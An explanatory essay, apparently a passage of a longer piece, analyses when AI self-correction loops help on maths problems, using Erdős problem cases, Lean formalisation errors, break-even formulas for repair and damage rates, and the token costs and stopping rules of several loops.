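The largest real-world case involves problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, more than a thousand of which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these responses but could not give a clear verdict on 12, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

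| Verdict on the other 200 responses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but missed what Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and addressed the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia's verifier let through many bad proofs, which is a failure of ordinary checking. More relevant to misreadings, 50 of the 63 technically correct responses (79%) solved the wrong problem, often a trivial one. Checking their steps more carefully would not have removed these responses, because the steps were sound.

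That 79% is not the rate at which Aletheia misinterprets problems. Misinterpreting a hard problem often makes it easy enough to solve. Suppose a system misinterprets 10 of 100 open problems, and solves eight of those 10 but only two of the other 90. Eight of its ten valid proofs then address the wrong problem, although it understood 90 of the 100 problems. When the intended problems are much harder than the misread versions, a checker that removes only invalid proofs raises the share of misreadings among the proofs that remain.

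According to Feng and colleagues, most of the misinterpretations arose because a technical term had more than one valid meaning, so the model was only partly at fault. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. "Convolution", for instance, can mean either of two ways of combining functions or sequences, and another round of checking with the same text could hardly have settled which one Erdős meant. Giving both the solver and the verifier the site's definitions would take fewer resources and probably be more effective.

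In other cases, the posted problem was wrong. Aletheia found a valid solution to problem 75, which is about infinite networks, as it was posted on Bloom's site. The site had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts explained that Erdős had misstated the problem there and stated it correctly in two other papers. Even someone who read the posted text perfectly would have answered a question Erdős didn't intend to ask.

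People can find such faults, but slowly. The longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether each valid solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Of the 13 solutions that addressed the intended problem, nine were for problems that already had solutions. The other four included at least a partly new result, though experts thought none of them substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

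### What a proof assistant certifies

Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and they check far more strictly than a language model does. But someone must first translate the problem into the formal language, and the program checks the proof against that translation. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a translation can be valid and provable yet change the meaning of the original problem.

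The problem about Janet's eggs shows how this can happen. If a model encodes her daily income as (16 × 7 − 3 − 4) × 2 ÷ 7, Lean will correctly certify that the result is 30, but the formula treats the seven eggs she uses each day as the number she uses each week. When the same model translates the question and writes the proof, even a check this strict doesn't catch the misreading.

In Erdős problem 728, the statement that was proved differed from the one intended. The problem is how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! with no remainder, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. In the version first posted, a and b had to be larger than some fixed fraction of n, and the question was whether the excess, a + b − n, could be larger than any chosen multiple of log n.

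That version has a trivial answer for any fraction below 1. If a and b both equal n, both products are n! × n!, so the first divides the second. The excess is n, which is larger than any fixed multiple of log n for large enough n. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, now contains a corrected version, in which the fraction must be small and the excess must lie between two chosen multiples of log n. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, attributes the omission of these conditions to the original source.

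Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had supplied the argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had translated it into Lean. The proof was valid for one reading of the problem, but the posted wording was vague. Mathematicians on the website's forum decided the result was only partial and agreed on what the problem should ask. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a proof of it.

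Lean found no errors on 4 January because the proof had none. The correction came from people who discussed what Erdős had meant. Once they had settled on a version of the problem, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle needed only one more round. This resembles the restatement test for misreadings. According to Sothanaphan, Barreto said that no human had contributed a mathematical idea to the second proof. But GPT-5.2 Pro was extending an argument it already had, so the restatement may not be the only reason it succeeded.

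### A misreading or an ambiguous question?

The wording of problem 728 allowed more than one reading, so GPT-5.2 Pro did not clearly misread it. The same is true of many of Aletheia's 50 empty solutions. Counting these cases as misreadings would make models look worse at understanding questions than they are. It would also lower the measured repair rate for misreadings, because a loop can't recover a condition that is missing from the problem statement.

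*Formal Conjectures* can be used to separate these cases. Its contributors have corrected 291 Lean statements that didn't match the intended problem, and the paper groups them by the source of the error.

| Where the fault lay | State of the original wording | Corrected statements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accurate and explicit | 252 | 87% |
| Missing detail | Accurate, but relied on unstated conventions | 23 | 8% |
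| Source | Not what its author meant | 16 | 5% |

Only the first group contains misreadings, and only some of its cases are misreadings. In 112 of the 252 cases, the person or model writing the statement had misplaced a bracket or overlooked how Lean defines something. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0. The other 140 misrepresented the original, for instance by omitting a stated condition, and are the closest equivalent to a model's misreading.

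An evaluator could apply the same test to ordinary questions before labelling any errors. If several informed people read only the text the model received and agree on what it means, a different reading by the model is a misreading. If they disagree, the question is ambiguous, and the evaluator should report it separately. If they agree but the author meant something else, the model has answered correctly and the question needs fixing.

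Mechanical checkers can still help people find these faults. Automated provers regularly try both to prove and to disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and when maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous open problem therefore suggests that the formal statement is faulty, even though Lean accepts the proof. Contributors also add simple test statements about each new definition, since a definition that gives the wrong result in an easy case is probably wrong in harder cases too.

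Even with these precautions, an audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that didn't faithfully match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original claim. Only the three weaker statements could let a system earn credit for proving less than the original problem requires.

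Mathematicians who work with Lean have learned to check first whether the formal statement matches the problem. When Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in November 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in a forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), that someone who knew the problem should check the formal statement before anyone celebrated. The statement did contain a condition that didn't belong, but Aristotle's proof didn't need it.

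The best protection against misreadings so far is to have people agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof to defend. In 2026, the formal proof of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, had to match a statement that other people had already added to *Formal Conjectures*, so the solver could not choose an easier reading.

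## How many rounds of checking are worth their cost?

Every round of checking uses tokens and can make right answers wrong. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how many answers are already right, the repair rate R (the share of wrong answers it corrects), the damage rate D (the share of right answers it makes wrong), and the price of the tokens.

### The break-even accuracy

If a share a of a model's answers is right, the share after one more round is

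a(1 − D) + (1 − a)R.

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the repairs. Accuracy rises only if repairs outnumber losses, which means (1 − a)R > aD, or

R ÷ D > a ÷ (1 − a).

Solving for a gives a break-even accuracy of R ÷ (R + D). A round of checking raises a model's accuracy if it starts below this level and lowers it if it starts above.

The invented loop from earlier, with an R of 25% and a D of 10%, has a break-even accuracy of 71.4%, so it helped a model that started at 60%. With the same rates, a model that starts at 80% would fall to 77%. More accurate models need a lower D relative to R, because they have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 95% accuracy there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so R must be more than 19 times D for the loop to help.

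If R and D stay the same, accuracy moves towards the break-even level, and each round closes a share R + D of the remaining gap. In the example, accuracy rises from 60% to 64.0%, 66.6% and 68.3% over three rounds, and never passes the break-even level of 71.4%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), derived a formula in which accuracy approaches a ceiling in this way. Each round gains less than the one before but costs about as much. Measurements on three models in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) fit this pattern, as gains shrank while token use and spending grew roughly linearly.

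### When a flag is worth a retry

Hegde reached the same condition from the side of the checker. Suppose a loop retries only the answers that a detector flags, and the detector's precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) is π. With R and D measured among the flagged answers alone, retrying N of them changes the number of right answers by

N[πR − (1 − π)D].

This is positive only if π > D ÷ (R + D). Since 1 − π is the accuracy of the flagged answers, that accuracy must again be below R ÷ (R + D).

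In the invented example, the checker flagged 20 wrong answers and nine right ones. The round repaired ten of those wrong answers (R = 50%) and spoiled six of those right ones (D = 67%), which puts the break-even precision at 57%. The actual precision was 69%, so the round gained four answers, as before.

Hegde's own figures for LLaMA-2-7B-chat were much closer to break-even. Retries corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers that the detector flagged (R = 12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 right answers it flagged (D = 74.6%). At those rates, the break-even precision is 85.9%, and the detector reached 87.6%. The net gain was eight correct answers across 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50).

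A better detector wouldn't have helped much. Hegde estimates that perfect precision with the same 540 retries would have gained 66 questions, the same number as doubling R. But precision was already near its maximum, while R had far more room to rise. At most 16% of the failures on the training questions had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. In the rest, the trace contained no false equation, or its first equation was false, so a retry was nearly a fresh attempt at a question the model had just failed.

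### The same test on newer models

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), applied the inequality R/D > a/(1 − a) to seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. When the models corrected themselves, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

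In the three models whose accuracy held steady or improved, checking changed fewer than 0.5% of correct answers to wrong ones. That threshold probably reflects how accurate current models are on these questions, and may not hold elsewhere. At a rate of 0.5%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy must correct more than 9.5% of its wrong answers for checking to improve its accuracy, while one that starts at 70% needs to correct only about 1.2%.

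Liu and Meng also changed D directly with a "verify-first" prompt, which cut GPT-4o-mini's D from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. If 2% was the rate per round, the original loss must have built up over several rounds, since one round could lower the score by at most two points. The prompt made little difference to models that already rarely damaged their answers. It stopped the harm but produced little repair, and Liu and Meng suspect that better repair requires training.

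### Slips run out first

R won't stay constant if a loop repairs some errors more easily than others. Suppose a model gets 70% of its questions right, makes slips on 15% and misreads 15%. Each round repairs 50% of the slips and 5% of the misreadings, and turns 3% of the right answers into slips. All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured the rate for misreadings. The last column shows what happens if the damage rate is 10% instead of 3%.

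| Round | Right | Slips | Misreadings | R in this round | Right, if D is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | | 70.0% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 9.6% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 7.1% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 5.9% | 12.9% | 20.5% | 72.7% |

The overall repair rate falls as fewer slips remain, although the separate rates for slips and misreadings stay the same. Misreadings make up half of the errors at the start and 68% after three rounds. A developer who measured R in the first round and assumed it stayed constant would predict 83.4% accuracy after three rounds, about two points too high. Ten rounds would raise accuracy to 85.9%, with the last seven together adding less than the first.

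If all the wrong answers were misreadings, even the gentler loop would lower accuracy. With an R of 5% and a D of 3%, one round would correct 1.5 answers in every hundred and spoil 2.1, reducing accuracy from 70% to 69.4%. At those rates, a round raises accuracy only if it starts below 62.5%.

### Thought-ICS: cutting before the first error

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tried to raise R by choosing more carefully how much of a trace to keep. In their loop, Thought-ICS, the model writes one complete step at a time, so each step has a clear boundary. The loop then runs as follows:

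1. The model judges whether its answer is right. If it says yes, the loop returns the answer.
2. Otherwise the model looks for the first wrong step. If it can't find one, the loop ends.
3. The loop deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining text.
4. The process repeats until an answer passes or the rounds run out.

The experiments used eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS families. The six benchmarks covered competition maths, word problems, common sense and graduate-level science, with 100 problems from each of five benchmarks and 40 from the sixth.

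With an oracle identifying the wrong answers, the loop raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, although part of that gain came from writing in separate steps. Models were two to four times more likely to fix their reasoning when the deleted part included the first error than when that error stayed in the text. They deleted the first error 60% to 80% of the time when they wrote in separate steps, but only 30% to 45% of the time when they wrote continuous text.

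A panel of three stronger models located the "first error" used as the reference, but the panel was unanimous in only 51% of cases. Errors that are easy to locate may also occur in easier problems, so the cut may not explain the whole difference. A cut before the first step is also clean, but it amounts to a fresh attempt. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the method corrects reasoning or just resamples in a more orderly way.

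Without the oracle, the loop did badly. The experiments covered a single check and three ways of combining nine checks. The last column of the table shows the break-even formula applied to the results.

| An answer goes back for repair if | Recall | Specificity | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds fault | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
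| Any of nine checks finds fault | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of the nine find fault | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine find fault | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

Requiring all nine checks to agree nearly halved the damage but cut repairs by almost as much, so the break-even accuracy barely changed. None of the four rules would help a model that already gets half of its answers right.

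Specificity also fell sharply over successive rounds, while recall rose. Some of this decline may be a selection effect. Right answers that the model recognises as right leave the loop early, so the right answers left after three rounds are ones it has already rejected three times.

The way a run ended turned out to be informative.

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
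|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model found fault but no wrong step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The rounds ran out | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Samanta and colleagues therefore added a fallback. If a run ends in either of the last two ways, the loop discards its revisions and returns the model's first answer. This lost a few repairs but avoided most of the damage, making the net effect positive in nearly every round. With the fallback, Thought-ICS did better than Self-Refine and CoVe for every model except the smallest Llama. Samanta and colleagues seem to have chosen the fallback after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

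### What the accuracy costs in tokens

Zou and colleagues recorded the accuracy and cost of several loops. Their own loop, AGPV, checks solutions claim by claim with mathematical software. Reflex has the model reflect on and rewrite its answer up to three times, and ProgCo-Py has it write and run checking programs. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 170 competition problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Points gained per 10,000 tokens |
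|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 52.9% | 6,510 | |
| Reflex | 60.0% | 19,370 | 3.7 |
| Self-Refine | 61.8% | 35,950 | 2.5 |
| AGPV | 72.4% | 89,230 | 2.2 |
| ProgCo-Py | 62.4% | About 17 million | Less than 0.01 |

The simplest loop improved accuracy the most per token, but AGPV reached the highest accuracy, so the better choice depends on the token budget. Zou and colleagues cut off each run at a fixed number of tokens after the first answer and took the last complete answer.

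| Method | Accuracy with up to 40,000 extra tokens | With up to 90,000 | With up to 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 59.4% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| AGPV | 54.7% | 65.9% | 74.1% |
| ProgCo-Py | 52.9% | 55.9% | 62.9% |

AGPV overtook Self-Refine at a budget of about 61,000 tokens. With smaller budgets, many AGPV runs used up their tokens on checking before completing a correction. Self-Refine hardly improved with a larger budget.

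Token counts also exaggerate the difference in price. About 10% of AGPV's tokens were output, compared with a third of Self-Refine's. The rest of AGPV's tokens were input, mostly solutions and software results. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, AGPV would cost about 1.5 times as much as Self-Refine, although it used 2.5 times as many tokens. AGPV also took about twice as long.

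AGPV could go further because it repaired more wrong answers and damaged fewer right ones. Over four models and up to three rounds, it repaired 38.7% of wrong answers and damaged 1.7% of right ones, so its break-even accuracy was 96%. Self-Refine repaired 17.3% and damaged 4.5%, so its break-even accuracy was 79%. AGPV gained 28 points on the problems that at most one of the four models had initially solved. It lost a little on those that all four had solved, because there were no wrong answers to repair and any loop that changes right answers must lose accuracy.

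Most of AGPV's gain came in the first round, when average accuracy over the four models rose from 42.2% to 60.4%. The next two rounds raised it to 62.6% and then 63.8%. Self-Refine's gains were smaller but more even, at 3.8, 2.4 and 1.9 points. AGPV's later gains could be small because the remaining errors were hard to repair, but its stopping rule could also explain them. AGPV returned 52.1% of solutions after the first check, and about a quarter of those were wrong and received no further checks.

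All four models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the loops would probably help less with models that already check their work while solving a problem.

### Loops against voting at equal cost

A developer can also use the same tokens for fresh attempts and take the most common answer. Voting works well against slips, because they tend to lead to different wrong answers while correct attempts agree. It works badly when the question's wording causes the same misreading in most attempts. If a model misreads a question in 80% of its attempts, a single attempt is right 20% of the time, but a majority of three is right only about 10%.

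The two-type example gives a rough comparison. We assume that the model always misreads the same 15% of questions and that each attempt at the others has an 82% chance of being right, which again gives 70% overall. We also assume that a round of checking and revising uses as much compute as two fresh attempts.

| Total cost, in attempts | Loop, with 3% damage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
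| 3 | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| 7 | 81.2% | 83.2% |

Voting is more accurate than the loop at every budget in the table, even though the loop repairs half of all slips in each round. But voting can never pass 85%, because it never corrects a misreading. The loop passes 85% in its ninth round, after using as much compute as 19 attempts. The example overstates the benefit of voting because it assumes slips are equally likely on every question. In practice, some questions are much harder than others, and a model that fails one of those usually fails it again.

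There is little direct evidence. Zou and colleagues tested a vote among three attempts, which averaged 39.6% over the four models, compared with 42.2% for the first answers. This wasn't a fair test of voting because they set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation that a vote needs. The vote also used few attempts. On DeepSeek Flash, the three attempts used 10,870 tokens, and AGPV's token budget would have allowed about 25.

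*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to equal compute by comparing 16 attempts, each corrected at most once, with 32 fresh attempts, using four reasoning models and six sets of maths problems. A small classifier flagged attempts that looked wrong, and a second classifier chose where to cut them. The model then saw the text before the cut, followed by a new user message telling it to resolve the problem concisely, and rewrote the rest.

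The corrected attempts were right 55.3% of the time on average, and the fresh ones 37.1%. But a user needs one answer, so the better comparison is accuracy after the classifier picks the most promising attempt for each question, which was 63.0% with correction and 52.0% without. Jeon and colleagues didn't report a majority vote.

The cap on output length may explain much of the gap. Many attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, especially those of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which got only 5.8% of the AIME 2024 problems right in fresh attempts. Telling a model to be concise helps it finish, whether or not its reasoning contained an error. When the researchers doubled the cap, their method's lead over the best competing correction method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. In their main results, they don't appear to have repeated the comparison with 32 fresh attempts under the doubled cap.

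A model that makes several fresh attempts at a problem can also lose a right answer by picking the wrong attempt. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of 86 AIME problems, but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Repeated checking and choosing among fresh attempts both depend on the model's judgment of its own work, unless a vote or an outside checker replaces that judgment.

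### Rules for stopping

Running a fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule, but no single number suits every task. *SVR* (2026) forced a model trained to check itself through one to ten rounds. On GSM8K, MATH-500 and two other maths sets, accuracy was highest after the first round, so further rounds either didn't help or lowered accuracy. Accuracy peaked at round nine on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and on the competition sets it peaked at round eight for AMC23 and round ten for AIME 2026. The competition sets are small, so their exact peaks mean little.

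Another option is to stop when the model approves its answer. In *ATLAS* (2026), this made Self-Refine stop after a single check on most questions. The rule uses little compute, but it keeps every wrong answer that the model fails to notice. A rule that stops when the answer no longer changes, like the convergence test that Wu and colleagues built into *CyberCorrect*, can also keep a wrong answer, because the answer won't change if the model repeats the same misreading in each round.

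A better rule estimates how likely the current answer is to be right, and compares that with the break-even level. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop*, call their version VRR-Stop:

1. Ask the checker eight times whether the current answer is right.
2. Combine the votes with the model's usual accuracy to estimate b, the probability that this answer is right.
3. Return the answer if b is at least R ÷ (R + D). Otherwise revise it.
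4. After a revision, reset b to b(1 − D) + (1 − b)R, and ask for new votes.

Here R and D are the rates for only the answers that the loop revises. The developer estimates them from up to 300 labelled revisions, and estimates the checker's error rates from patterns in repeated votes. In the invented example, R and D for revised answers are 50% and 67%, so the threshold is 43%. If the checker votes once and accepts an answer, b rises from 60% to 72%, which is above the threshold, so the loop should stop. If it rejects the answer, b falls to 31%, which is below the threshold, so the loop should revise.

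The table gives small models' accuracy on GSM8K. In the stress tests, a mismatched prompt made revision very harmful. The VRR-Guard fallback keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes.

| Setting | No revision | Five forced rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
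| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress test | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress test | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the first stress test, VRR-Stop beat five forced rounds by 60.6 points and no revision by 2.2 points, though the smaller gain could be chance. The comparison with no revision is more useful, because few developers would run five rounds that turn most of their right answers into wrong ones. In the favourable setting, five forced rounds did better than either rule.

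The experiment does show how far the threshold can move. It was 95% in the favourable setting and 29% in a stress test, so the same level of confidence can be a reason to continue in one system and to stop in another. In the Llama row, the checker accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so its votes carried hardly any information, and VRR-Stop's estimates were badly off. A developer should first test the checker on labelled answers, and use the cautious fallback if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

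### When to stop, restart or ask the user

The break-even rule ignores the price of a round. Let c be that price and v the value of a right answer, in the same currency. Another round is then worth running only if

(1 − b)R − bD > c ÷ v,

which lowers the threshold for b to (R − c/v) ÷ (R + D). For a whole batch of answers, b is the current accuracy. In the two-type example with 3% damage, the first four rounds gain 6.2, 3.2, 1.8 and 1.2 points. If a right answer is worth a dollar and a round costs two cents, each round must gain at least two points, so two rounds are worth running. With 10% damage the first round gains 1.3 points, and none is.

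Revising isn't the only way to continue. For one answer, the options have these chances of ending in a right answer:

- stopping now: b
- revising: b(1 − D) + (1 − b)R
- starting afresh: p, the model's accuracy on fresh attempts at questions like this one
- asking the user: q, the model's accuracy once the user has clarified the question

The best choice has the highest chance of producing a correct answer, after subtracting its cost as a share of v. For a rejected answer in the invented example, that chance is 31% if the model stops and 45% if it revises. If a fresh attempt costs the same as a revision, it is better only if the model gets more than 45% of questions with rejected answers right. The model's overall accuracy of 60% doesn't show whether it does, because the checker tends to reject answers to harder questions.

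The Thought-ICS results suggest that revising works better than starting over when the trace begins correctly. If the first step or the whole plan is wrong, a fresh attempt is safer, because there is little to keep and leaving the old trace in view may lead the model to repeat the mistake.

Neither option helps much with a persistent misreading. At the invented rate of 5% a round, repairing one takes 20 rounds on average, which costs 40 cents at two cents a round, and each round could also make a right answer wrong. Asking the user may well cost less, and only the user can settle what ambiguous wording means. Asking about every question would defeat the purpose of using a model, so the difficulty is knowing when to ask.

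Some cases worth passing to a person can be identified without an answer key. If fresh attempts split between two readings of the question, the user can say which one is right. Runs that reach the round limit are also worth passing on. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, 12.9% of solutions reached the limit and failed the last check, and only 20.5% of those were right. Passing them to a person would have caught 28% of all the wrong answers. If no person is available, returning the first answer is a reasonable default, as in Thought-ICS.

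| What the loop finds | Next step |
|---|---|
| The answer passes a checker with a good record | Stop |
| One step is wrong, after a sound beginning | Redo the solution from that step |
| The first step or the whole plan is wrong | Start afresh |
| The checker finds fault but can't locate it | Return the first answer, or ask if a mistake would be costly |
| Fresh attempts split between two readings | Ask the user which is meant |
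| The rounds run out | Ask the user, or return the first answer |

No published study seems to have tested this combination of rules. The later rows also miss any misreading that the model repeats in every attempt and accepts in every check. The other 72% of wrong answers in Zou and colleagues' experiment had passed a check. When a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the model can restate the question and ask the user to confirm it before solving it, which takes a few dozen tokens and a moment of the user's time.
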